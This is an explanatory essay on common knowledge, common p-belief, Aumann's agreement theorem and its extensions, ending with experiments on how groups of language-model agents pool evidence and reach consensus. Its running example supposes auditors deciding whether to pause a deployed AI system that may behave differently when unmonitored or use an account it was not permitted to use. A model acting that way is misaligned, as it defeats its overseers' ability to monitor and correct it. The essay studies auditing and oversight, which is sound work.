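So an email system that is reliable enough for D and A alone is not reliable enough once B joins. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. If a single mailing list delivers the report to everyone or to no one, a reader who has the report can be certain that all the others have it, even if the list fails 10% of the time. Shared failures therefore help readers know who else has the report, although they make a set of tests less informative.

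*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama 2015) describes a game in which a player gets 1 − p if everyone acts, −p for acting when someone else does not, and 0 for not acting. With p = 0.9 and all payoffs multiplied by ten, this is exactly the pause game with g = 1 and c = 9. Suppose each party knows whether it has the report and would never pause without it. A plan to pause is then stable, meaning no party does better by departing from it, exactly when the event that everyone pauses under the plan is 0.9-evident. The largest such event consists of the states where the report is common 0.9-belief. The ten readers therefore have no stable plan under which all of them pause, although each has a conclusive report.

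The idea applies well beyond this one game. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) describes Monderer and Samet's result as a breakthrough. People can behave in about the same way if common p-belief in a claim replaces common knowledge of it, but not if they have only a finite number of levels of knowledge. (Both papers write "common belief" for common p-belief.) In general, p must be close to 1, but for a particular joint action it only has to reach the threshold that the payoffs set.

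Lowering the threshold can therefore work as well as improving the emails. Morris reports a result that he proved with Kajii for two parties who start from the same probabilities. Take an event that combines one fact known to D with one fact known to A, such as each of them having a copy of the report. For any threshold t below one half, the event is common t-belief with probability at least:

1 − (1 − P) × (1 − t) / (1 − 2t)

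Suppose D and A agree to compensate whoever pauses alone, which lowers c from 9 to 0.25 and the threshold to 0.2. An event with probability 0.95 is then common 0.2-belief at least 93% of the time, whatever else the two have seen. The email game shows that no similar guarantee exists for thresholds above one half.

### Why many levels can still fall short

In the email game, D and A can have 198 levels of certainty about r without common 0.9-belief in it. Suppose they tried to pause whenever the computers had sent at least 100 emails in total. If the total is exactly 100, D has sent 50 emails and received 49 replies. D assigns probability 0.51 to its 50th email having been lost, in which case the total is 99 and A will not pause. The event "at least 100 emails" is therefore not 0.9-evident. Nor is any other set of states in which both believe r, because at the lowest total in the set, one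 of them assigns probability 0.51 to a state outside it.

A finite number of levels at the actual state moves this weak point further away but does not remove it, because common p-belief requires confidence at every state in the event, including those at its edge.

An endless list of beliefs about beliefs can still fall short of common p-belief. Morris compares common p-belief with iterated p-belief, which requires only that A p-believes r, that A p-believes that B p-believes r, that A p-believes that B p-believes that A p-believes r, and so on, with the same for B. The two notions are equivalent when p is 1, but they differ for lower values because someone may p-believe each of two claims without p-believing both together.

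One of Morris's examples has six equally likely states, numbered 1 to 6. Let r be true in states 1, 2 and 3, and let p be 0.6. A cannot tell state 1 from state 2, or 5 from 6, but recognises states 3 and 4. B can tell only whether the state is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. The actual state is 3.

A knows that the state is 3. B gives probability 1/3 to each of states 1, 3 and 4, and so gives r probability 2/3. A 0.6-believes r in states 1, 2 and 3, so B also gives probability 2/3 to "A 0.6-believes r". A 0.6-believes that B 0.6-believes r in states 3 and 4, so B gives that probability 2/3 too. The pattern continues indefinitely, so r is iterated 0.6-belief.

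But A holds both of these beliefs only in state 3, and B assigns that state a probability of 1/3. So B does not 0.6-believe that both of them 0.6-believe that both 0.6-believe r, which means common 0.6-belief fails at the third level.

Morris constructs examples in which an event is almost always iterated p-belief, with p as close to 1 as desired, but is never common belief at any fixed level above one half. These examples need many states, because with n states, iterated p-belief guarantees common belief at level 1 − 2ⁿ(1 − p). With six states, for example, iterated 0.9985-belief guarantees common 0.9-belief. Because 2ⁿ grows so quickly, this guarantee is of little use in a realistic model of an audit.

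### Weaker substitutes

Parties who need a guarantee rather than a high probability can drop the requirement that they all pause at the same time. Halpern and Moses define three weaker forms of common knowledge. Each keeps the circular definition of common knowledge but replaces "everyone knows" with a looser condition about when the parties come to know.

| Substitute | What replaces "everyone knows" | What it suffices for | What emails must do |
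|---|---|---|---|
| Within a time limit ε | Everyone knows at some point in the same period of length ε | Pauses at most ε apart | Reach everyone, at times at most ε apart |
| Eventual | Everyone knows at some time, past or future | If one party pauses, all do at some time | Reach everyone, with no limit on delay |
| Timestamped | Everyone knows when their own clock shows T | Each party pauses when its own clock shows T | Reach everyone before any clock shows T |

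Suppose emails always arrive within one hour. If D pauses and emails A and B at once, and each of them pauses on reading the email, all three will pause within an hour of each other. If pausing alone for an hour does little harm, this may be as good as pausing together. Halpern and Moses note that this kind of guarantee is the goal of some protocols for getting computers to agree on a value even if some of them are faulty.

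If emails always arrive but may take any length of time, the same plan ensures only that A and B will eventually pause. In that case, no plan can ensure that they pause within a fixed period of D's pause.

The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on how closely the clocks agree. If they all agree exactly, it amounts to common knowledge at time T. If they differ by at most ε, it implies common knowledge within the time limit ε, and if each clock is only guaranteed to show T eventually, it implies eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses think timestamped common knowledge is often the most natural notion for systems that work in phases. Auditors who agree that a finding counts as shared "at the end of the review" rely on something similar, even if they finish on different days.

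None of the three helps D arrange a pause if emails may never arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that if a claim would never become eventual common knowledge without any messages, then it never does, however many messages get through. So D and A cannot even guarantee that if one pauses, the other eventually will. If every email arrives and the two acknowledge each other forever, each finite level of "everyone will at some time know" holds, but eventual common knowledge does not. As with iterated p-belief, the infinite list of these levels is weaker than the circular definition.

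The proof depends on what the parties do when they hear nothing. The generals stay in camp if no messenger arrives, but D and A could agree to treat silence as a reason to pause. Suppose their clocks agree exactly and each emails "OK" to the other every hour, as long as every earlier "OK" from the other arrived within the hour. If one email fails, its intended recipient stops sending, so an hour later the other party also misses an "OK". Both therefore learn, at most an hour apart, that an email has failed. Halpern and Moses use this example to show that failed communication can create common knowledge within a time limit.

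D and A can turn it into a rule for pausing. Each pauses as soon as an "OK" is missing, and if D finds that r is true, D pauses at the next hour and sends nothing. A then pauses one hour later, however unreliable the emails are. A can't tell whether D found a violation or an email failed, and most pauses may be false alarms. They send 48 emails a day, so with a loss rate of 0.05, the chance that at least one fails on a given day is 91%. With a loss rate of one in a million, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.7% a year.

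## When shared estimates must agree

D, A and B may want to share probabilities instead of verdicts. Suppose A gives r probability 0.9 after testing the system, B gives it 0.3, and they tell each other so in a meeting. They might decide to leave it there and agree to disagree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that they cannot do this if three assumptions hold:

1. A and B have a common prior, so before seeing any evidence they gave every state the same probability.
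2. Each reaches a posterior by Bayesian updating, which means removing the states that their evidence rules out and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest.
3. Their posteriors for r are common knowledge.

Under these assumptions the two posteriors are equal, even if A and B have no idea what evidence the other has.

An agent's evidence divides the states into cells of states that the agent cannot tell apart. Let F be the set of states that chains of A's and B's links can reach from the actual state. F consists of whole cells of A's, because a chain that reaches one state in a cell can go on to all the others. Since A's posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value, q_A, in each of these cells. So r has a share q_A of the probability in each cell, and therefore in F as a whole. But F also consists of whole cells of B's, so by the same argument r's share of the probability in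 F is q_B, and therefore q_A = q_B.

A and B must also each understand how the other's evidence works, since otherwise A could not infer anything from B's estimate. The announcement of CREST's *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language* (2026), which marked the theorem's fiftieth anniversary, includes common knowledge of the cells in its statement of the theorem. Aumann argues that this assumption loses no generality, because a complete description of a state already covers how each person gets information. It is still demanding for an audit, because A's model needs a state for every test that B might have run and every result B might have got.

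### Knowing each other's estimates is not enough

A and B can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states:

| State | Is r true? | A considers possible | A's estimate | B considers possible | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | yes | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
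| 4 | yes | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

At state 1, A knows that B's estimate is 1/3, and B knows that A's is 1/2. But B considers state 3 possible. In state 3, A would consider state 4 possible, and B's estimate in state 4 is 1. B's estimate is therefore not common knowledge.

A and B come to agree once they announce their estimates, even though each already knew the other's. When B announces 1/3, everyone can rule out state 4. If the true state were 3, A would now be certain that r is false. So when A repeats the estimate of 1/2, everyone can rule out state 3 too, and B's estimate rises to 1/2.

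### Estimates that are almost common knowledge

If A and B exchange estimates by email, the estimates may be common p-belief (believed with probability at least p at every level) without being common knowledge. Monderer and Samet proved in 1989 that the estimates can then differ by at most 2(1 − p). Later work halved this limit to 1 − p, and the same argument can prove both limits.

Let F now be the p-evident event that makes the two estimates common p-belief, and let x be the probability of r within F. Take all of A's cells that overlap with F. Across these cells together, r has probability q_A, and at least a share p of their probability lies inside F. The rest, at most 1 − p, could consist entirely of states where r is true or entirely of states where it is false. So:

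px ≤ q_A ≤ px + (1 − p)

The same limits apply to q_B, so each estimate is within 1 − p of x, which gives the original bound. Both estimates also lie in a single interval of width 1 − p, which gives the sharper bound.

No better bound is possible, as an example with 22 equally likely states shows. F contains 18 of them, and r is true in nine of those. In two further states r is true, and A cannot tell these from the states in F, but B can. In the last two r is false, and B cannot tell these from the states in F, but A can. When the actual state is in F, A's estimate is 11/20 and B's is 9/20. Both agents give F probability 0.9, so their estimates are common 0.9-belief, and the estimates differ by exactly 0.1.

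A's estimate of 0.9 and B's estimate of 0.3 differ by 0.6, so if A and B share a prior, their estimates cannot be common p-belief for any p above 0.4. If two auditors share a prior and their estimates are this far apart, neither can be confident that they both know each other's estimates.

### How a conversation reaches agreement

In Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), *Rational Dialogues*, a Bayesian dialogue is an exchange in which two people take turns stating their current probability for an event. The same two economists proved in 1982 that such a dialogue always ends in agreement. With finitely many states, it must end because every announcement that changes someone's mind rules out at least one state.

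For example, suppose D has nine builds of the system, numbered 1 to 9, each equally likely to be the deployed one, and r is true only if the deployed build is 3 or 4. A's evidence shows which of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the deployed build. B's evidence shows which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. The deployed build is number 1, and A speaks first.

| Announcement | Builds it rules out | Why | Builds left |
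|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | A would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| B: 1/2 | 5, 6 | B would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| A: 1/3 | 4 | A would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B: 1/3 | none | B would say 1/3 for each build left | 1 to 3 |

A gives 1/3 as its estimate for r twice, but B learns more from the second announcement. After the first, build 4 is still possible. If the build were number 4, B's reply would have made A certain of r, so A's second 1/3 rules that build out. B then abandons its estimate of 1/2, while A's estimate stays at 1/3 throughout.

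A Bayesian dialogue therefore differs from haggling, in which A and B might have settled near 5/12. Aaronson illustrates the difference in *The Complexity of Agreement* with a result by the economist Robin Hanson. In the example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, not 10% or 15%. He may go a little higher or lower depending on what else he knows, but Alice's estimate already takes into account everything she knows about his information.

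Estimates reveal less when nobody knows how much evidence is behind them. Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything. Someone who has seen one toss land heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and someone who has seen one tail gives it 1/3. If both know that the other saw one toss, the estimates reveal the tosses, and both move to 1/2. But a person who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, each may reasonably give more weight to their own, and they may need several more rounds of exchanging estimates to agree. Similarly, if an auditor reports only "two in three", others can't tell how much testing was behind it.

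Even people who already agree can learn from saying so. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, has an example with coin flips that works equally well with transcripts. Suppose r has prior probability 0.5. There are two transcripts of the system's work, and each looks suspicious with probability 0.9 if r is true and 0.1 if it is false. A and B each read one at random, without knowing which one the other read. Both find theirs suspicious, so both give r probability 0.9. When A announces this, B learns that A's transcript was suspicious too, though it may have been the same one. B moves to:

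(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94

A reaches the same figure once B announces it. If A and B had also said which transcript each had read, they would have ended at 0.9 or about 0.99.

### Agreement is not pooled evidence

A and B can agree immediately on the probability of r even when their combined evidence would show whether r is true. Suppose the system used one of two accounts and had permission for only one of them. A can see which account it used, and B can see which one it was allowed to use. Both accounts are equally likely in each case, and the two facts are independent. r is true if the system used the account it wasn't allowed to use. Whatever A and B see, each of them gives r a probability of 1/2.

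Both therefore say 1/2. They would have said this in all four possible states, so the announcements rule none of them out. Their estimates were common knowledge before anyone spoke, and Aumann's theorem holds. But by pooling what they know, A and B could work out whether r is true, so either r or its denial is distributed knowledge. One sentence from A about the account would show which. The hidden-profile experiments described in the next section test groups of language models on a related problem.

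In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet show when two agents can have common knowledge that their posteriors are equal. There must be a finite event at which the agents have common knowledge that they cannot tell whether the claim is true, and they must still have this common knowledge after the event itself becomes common knowledge. The two accounts meet this condition when the event is all four states.

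Cases like this are rare in the sense that a slight change in the probabilities makes the estimates reveal the evidence. In the review's version, Alice and Bob each see one of two dice and estimate the chance that the dice match. With fair dice, both always say 1/6. If the dice are slightly uneven, so that each number has a different probability, Alice's estimate reveals what she rolled. Similarly, if the system used the first account 50.1% of the time and B had the same odds for the permitted account, their exact estimates would reveal all the evidence. But in practice auditors round, so 49.9% and 50.1% both become "about 50%" and the evidence stays hidden.

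Agreement does bring accuracy when the parties' evidence meets a condition called rectangle substitutes, which is used in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). Roughly, each party's evidence must become less valuable the more one already knows of the other's. The two accounts are the opposite case, since each fact is worthless without the other and decisive with it. When the condition holds, any protocol that brings two parties close enough to agreement also brings them close to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their evidence.

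*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for harder problems. When agents who need to choose an action keep telling each other which action currently looks best, the value they are guaranteed to achieve falls exponentially with the number of bits the problem requires them to exchange. The paper also finds that earlier conditions for accuracy, including rectangle substitutes, hold only where a fixed number of bits would be enough anyway. So D, A and B should exchange the evidence itself where they can, and treat matching estimates as a poor replacement for it.

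### How many messages agreement takes

A dialogue that always ends might still take centuries. Aaronson expected to find that honest, rational people disagree because they would have to talk for too long, but he proved the opposite. Two people with a common prior will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order:

1 / (δε²)

The formula does not include the size of the evidence, so the result is the same whether the logs have a thousand lines or a billion. To agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9, A and B need on the order of 1,000 messages. They need on the order of 8,000 to agree within 0.05 with probability 0.95, and a million to agree within 0.01 with probability 0.99.

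The bound follows from the fact about Alice and Bob. Once A has announced an estimate, B's next estimate equals it on average. Each message therefore raises the average squared estimate by the average squared gap between the new estimate and the last one. If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the rise is at least δε². A squared probability is never more than 1, so a rise of that size can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. The average squared error falls by the same amount at each step, so the parties learn more from disagreements that take longer to resolve.

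Aaronson shows that messages of two bits each are enough, for example to say whether one's estimate is well above, well below or close to the other's. He also finds cases where repeatedly announcing one's full estimate needs almost 1/ε² bits, and in some of these another protocol needs fewer. For N people the order becomes Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one person to another. If D, A and B all hear everything, d is 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 again give an order of 3,000. If each can only pass messages to the next in a circle, d is 2 and the order is 12,000.

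Two features of the guarantee matter for an audit. First, the probability 1 − δ is an average over the prior, so if everyone initially gives r a probability of 0.02, a guarantee with δ = 0.05 could fail in every state where r is true. Second, near-agreement can be temporary. Aaronson warns that two people may nearly agree for many rounds and then suddenly disagree sharply, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows that the rectangle substitutes condition rules this out.

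### Parties who start from different priors

D built the system and A finds faults for a living, so they may not have a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026; titled *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* in an earlier 2025 version) studies agreement without one. N agents, who may be people or AI systems, discuss M tasks. Each task has up to D̂ possible states and a quantity between 0 and 1 that the agents estimate, such as how well an outcome serves a given value. The agents succeed if, on every task, every pair's estimates end up within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

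The prior distance ν between two agents is the smallest total change that would make their priors equal. If A initially gives r probability 0.5 and D gives it 0.1, then ν = |0.5 − 0.1| + |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.8.

Nayebi proves lower bounds, which no protocol of the given type can beat in the worst case, and an upper bound, which a particular protocol achieves. All of these bounds leave out constant factors.

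| Bound | Size | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | MN² log(1/ε) bits | Every protocol |
| Lower | MN²(D̂ν + log(1/ε)) bits | Protocols in which each bit has limited weight as evidence and the agents first construct a common prior in a standard way |
| Upper | MN²D̂ + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | Agents with unlimited computing power |

Under the first bound, ten times as many tasks require ten times as many bits, and twice as many agents require four times as many. Nayebi concludes that nobody can efficiently align AI systems with "all human values", and that people should agree on a short list of values. The argument is sound as a warning about worst cases, but the proof relies on specially constructed tasks and priors. Real values probably overlap a good deal, so agreeing on them could take fewer bits.

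In the first stage of the protocol behind the upper bound, the agents take turns announcing their estimates, and after each round they check whether a single prior could have produced everyone's current beliefs. If one could, they all adopt it and move to the second stage, which continues with Aaronson's method. The first term of the bound covers the search for this prior, and the second covers the rest. For three agents, one task, ε = δ = 0.1, and a system described by 20 yes-or-no features, which has about a million states, the first term is about 9 million and the second about 22 million. With 30 features, the first term grows to nearly 10 billion.

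In the search stage, Nayebi's proof assumes that agents who still disagree will soon receive a message that surprises one of them and rules out some states. This holds under a common prior, but can fail without one. Suppose A and D have no evidence about r, start at 0.5 and 0.1, and know this about each other. Neither learns anything from the other's announcement, so they can repeat their numbers forever without finding a common prior. The upper bound does not seem to cover this case, so it needs a further assumption about what evidence the agents hold.

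### What noise and limited computing power cost

Aaronson's agents sometimes add random noise to their messages. An agent with limited computing power can only approximate its estimate by sampling. If the exact value lies on the border between two possible messages, a tiny error makes the agent send the wrong one. Noise blurs the border, so such errors have little effect on which message is sent. Agents with unlimited computing power can add the noise and still need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages.

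The heavy computation comes from working out what to send. To interpret B's message, A has to simulate what B would have said in many sampled states, which requires simulating how B would have interpreted A's earlier messages, and so on back to the start. In Nayebi's version, each step needs at least 1/α samples, where α is between ε/50 and ε/40. For ε = 0.1 that means at least 400 samples per step, so ten nested steps require at least about 10²⁶.

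In Nayebi's example, the two agents even have a common prior. They have one task, only need to agree to within 1/2 with probability 1/2, and must be reasonably hard to tell apart from perfect Bayesians. The upper bound on the number of sampling and evaluation steps has about 19 trillion digits. It applies to one method, so it doesn't show that ordinary agents need anywhere near that many steps.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound for sampling methods like this one. If two priors differ by only ν, the agents may need about 1/ν samples before they start talking. An auditor looking for a failure that occurs once in a million cases will usually see nothing in a thousand samples, whatever the protocol. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating tests on the situations where failures would be most dangerous. The proof works for noise whose probabilities change gradually, but not for noise spread evenly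 over an interval.

### Parties who are only calibrated

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both the prior and Bayesian updating with a weaker requirement, calibration. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, the event happens on 70% of the days for which they gave it probability 0.7.

Collina and colleagues study two parties who discuss a new case each day and learn the outcome at the end of it. Both parties must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. For example, the event must have happened on 40% of the days when B's last estimate was 0.3 and A replied with 0.4. The same must hold for every other pair of estimates and every round of the conversation. A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, but much simpler reasoners can meet it too. Collina and colleagues give an efficient procedure that turns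 any prediction model into a party that approximately satisfies it, whoever the other party is.

If both parties satisfy this condition, then over enough days they agree to within ε after at most about 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound but doesn't require a prior. If they only need to choose an action, such as whether to pause the system, they can announce the action they favour instead of a probability. The limit then falls to about 1/(εδ), where ε is now the loss each would accept from following the other's choice. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. With more than two parties, it is enough for one party and each of the others to be calibrated towards each other.

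This is the most practical of the agreement results, but it requires feedback. The claim r concerns how the system behaves when nobody is monitoring it, and D, A and B may never find out whether it is true. They could apply the method to individual sessions by making a forecast for each one and checking it forensically later. But if they can check only monitored sessions, they can infer little about the others from good calibration on those. Calibration doesn't solve the problem of the two accounts either. If a new pair of accounts comes up each day, A and B can say 1/2 every day, be perfectly calibrated, agree at once and never learn anything.

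### The dispute over common priors

Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann admits that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities. But he does not find this conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic bias or of ignoring unpleasant information, in which case their disagreement need not come from different priors.

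In the economist Stephen Morris's version of the objection, people with a common prior could never publicly disagree about anything, however different their information. Apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, so on this argument they do not have a common prior. Experts who know each other's views well and still disagree about AI risk seem to be an example.

Faruk Gul raised a different objection in 1998, and Aumann published a reply. In many models, the states are built from the agents' present beliefs, including their beliefs about each other. The "prior" in such a model does not describe an earlier time when the agents lacked information, so Harsanyi's argument about people with the same information does not apply.

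One response to Gul's worry is that a common prior limits what agents can believe now. When there are finitely many states, agents' beliefs are compatible with a common prior exactly when there is no bet that they commonly know to be favourable to each of them. If it is common knowledge that A gives r probability 0.9 and B gives it 0.3, both expect to gain from a bet on r at even odds, so no common prior fits their beliefs. This makes the assumption testable, but it doesn't explain why rational people's beliefs should be compatible with a common prior.

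Aaronson is more sympathetic to common priors. He argues that if two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, such as their careers or teachers. Before that influence they had the same prior, so they differ only in experience. If you keep tracing the causes back, only differences in their genes remain. Aaronson asks how much you should trust an opinion if you would hold the opposite one with different genes.

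The argument is a reason not to prefer your own prior just because it is yours. But it treats every influence on a person as evidence, and a career in auditing may change how someone weighs a suspicious log without giving them any information about the system. Two auditing programs that run on the same model may come closer to a common prior than any two people, but they would probably also share that model's blind spots.

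### When beliefs can be false

Parties with a common prior can still agree to disagree if their beliefs can be false. *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem* (Tarbush, 2011) gives a two-state example that fits A and B. The proposition r is true in one state and false in the other, but in both states A is certain that r is false and B is certain that it is true. Their beliefs obey KD45, and their disagreement is common belief. They could share a prior that gave each state probability 1/2, as long as each updated it on something they wrongly treated as beyond doubt.

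Aumann's proof fails here because it needs A's cells to cover every state in F. A considers only the second state possible, so A's estimate gives no information about r's share of the first. Likewise, B's estimate gives no information about r's share of the second. Qualitative agreement, Bonanno and Nehring's condition about openly recognised error, rules out this example.

In 2010, Dov Samet found a version of the theorem that uses actions instead of probabilities, and Tarbush extends it to false beliefs. It relies on an interpersonal sure-thing principle, under which if you believe that someone is better informed than you, whatever they know, and that they would take a certain action, you take that action too. The theorem also requires an agent who is less informed than everyone else. Under these two conditions, if everyone's actions are common belief, everyone takes the same action.

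Suppose D has a new intern who knows less than either auditor. If A openly favoured a pause and B openly opposed it, the intern would have to copy both of them, which is impossible. So A and B must favour the same action.

Tarbush finds this result worrying. Adding the intern to the two-state example forces A and B to act alike, although they are still certain of opposite things. Either their actions never depended on r, which makes their agreement trivial, or both must act as if they did not know whether r was true. The intern's presence gives neither of them a reason to do that. It is more natural to reject the principle in such cases, since an intern who sees two confident auditors contradict each other should not assume that both are better informed.

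Tarbush therefore offers a condition that doesn't require the intern. For any two agents, there must be some reachable state in which both consider exactly the same states possible. The two-state example doesn't meet this condition, because A and B never consider the same state possible. If the condition holds, the sure-thing principle is again enough to make openly known actions equal. For D, A and B, it is enough if A shares such a state with B and B shares one with D. But auditors who all trust the same faulty test easily satisfy the condition, because it only requires their information to match, even if it is wrong.

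## What groups of language-model agents do in experiments

Suppose D, A and B are language-model agents that examine the deployed system and send each other messages. An experiment on whether they reach common belief in r would have to measure three things:

1. Pooling: whether the agents reach the verdict that their combined evidence supports.
2. Agreement: whether they all end up with the same verdict.
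3. Beliefs about others: whether each agent expects the others to believe r, and expects them to expect the same in return.

A group can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. In the example of the two accounts, A and B agree immediately but pool no information. Agents that run on the same model might also give matching answers without any view of what the others believe.

The HiddenBench benchmark measures how well agents pool information. Three studies measure agreement. In two of them, agents try to settle on a number, and in the third they play a game in which players must take a risk together. A fourth study of agreement uses questions with known answers, so it also measures whether the agents are right. Agents' beliefs about others are harder to observe. Two studies infer them from choices in games and from what the models write, and another paper proposes an experiment in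 which researchers would ask the agents directly.

### Facts that agents do not mention

In a hidden profile, the facts that all group members share favour a wrong answer, but the facts that only one member has reveal the right one when the group pools them. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the method in 1985 to study human groups. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) uses it in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks.

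In one task, four leaders of a village must decide where to evacuate people after heavy rain. They have three options:

| Destination | What all four leaders know | What only one leader knows | What all the facts together imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and the hotels are ready with supplies | Leader 1: the river is just below the bridge. Leader 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute | The bridge is about to flood |
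| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and the town offers shelter and volunteers | Leader 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Leader 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck | The tunnel is blocked |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails and the school lacks privacy | Nothing | The driveway is still open |

North Hill is the right answer, although it looks worst on the shared facts. Leader 1 knows that the river is still below the bridge, which makes West City seem reachable. Leader 2 knows about the dam but not how high the water already is. As with the two accounts, each fact means little alone, but together they rule out a destination. The leaders don't know that their information differs, so none of them has an obvious reason to think that the others are missing a fact.

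Li and colleagues gave this task and two others to 96 people, who chatted online in groups of four for 15 minutes. Each person earned $1 for a right answer and another $1 if the whole group was right. The researchers also gave the tasks to groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows how often people and agents chose the right answer.

| | Before discussion, with some of the facts | After discussion | Alone, with all the facts |
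|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a complete set of facts, but worse at getting one out of a discussion.

Li and colleagues found the same gap when they ran the full benchmark on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups chose the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1% in groups and about 98% alone. Groups of GPT-5-Nano agents did no better after discussion than before. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group.

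These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only their own share. This selected for tasks where partial evidence misleads, so the benchmark doesn't show how often real evidence is spread out this way.

### What helps agents pool their evidence

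The agents failed mainly because they didn't mention facts to each other; they could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues automatically added everything an agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised accuracy less, to 24.1% and 71.3%, because it could only summarise facts that someone had already mentioned.

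Asking the agents to share information was less effective than forcing them to. On the three tasks that people also did, GPT-4.1 scored 20% to 24% when the prompt encouraged cooperation, 36.7% when it said that the agents had different information, and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. So the agents failed only partly because they didn't know that their information differed. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with 15, then fell to 13.3% with 20.

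Bigger groups generally did worse. After discussion, groups of three were right 51.4% of the time, groups of four 32.1%, groups of five 18.0%, groups of six 28.3% and groups of seven 2.3%. Groups of different sizes did different tasks, and the three largest sizes had only five tasks each, so the tasks may explain some of this variation. But accuracy should fall somewhat as groups grow when every member holds a fact the group needs. If each agent mentioned its fact 80% of the time, independently of the others, 51% of groups of three would mention all their facts, but only 21% of groups of seven would.

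A dissenter helped some groups and harmed others. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the rest, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same change cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because Gemini-2.5-Flash's results without a dissenter vary widely, from 17.3% on the 18 tasks to 55.0% on the whole benchmark.

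A short protocol improved accuracy for all three models tested. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

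The protocol suits these tasks unusually well. In most of them, each agent has only one private fact, and the private facts count against the option that looks best at first, so asking for reasons against the leading option is nearly the same as asking for the private facts. In an audit, D, A and B might each have thousands of lines of logs and no idea which line matters to the others. The protocol would still take little effort to try there, but the improvement could be much smaller.

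Some of the better models seemed to notice what other agents knew or didn't know. Li and colleagues quote one agent telling another, "Your point about the dam is new to me." Groups of weaker models tended to agree on East Town before the private facts came up, and perhaps even shared a false belief that it was the right choice.

### Agreeing on a number

Pooling failures could explain why agents reach the wrong answer, but agents may also fail to agree when no answer is better than another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a task with nothing at stake. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. Each round, the agents propose a number and give a reason, read each other's proposals, and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

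A run reaches valid consensus if every honest agent ends with the same number and one of them started with it. The researchers ran the game 600 times without any saboteurs, using two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Some prompts said that malicious agents might be present, and others did not mention them.

| Runs without saboteurs | Share that ended in valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
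| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention them | 75.4% |

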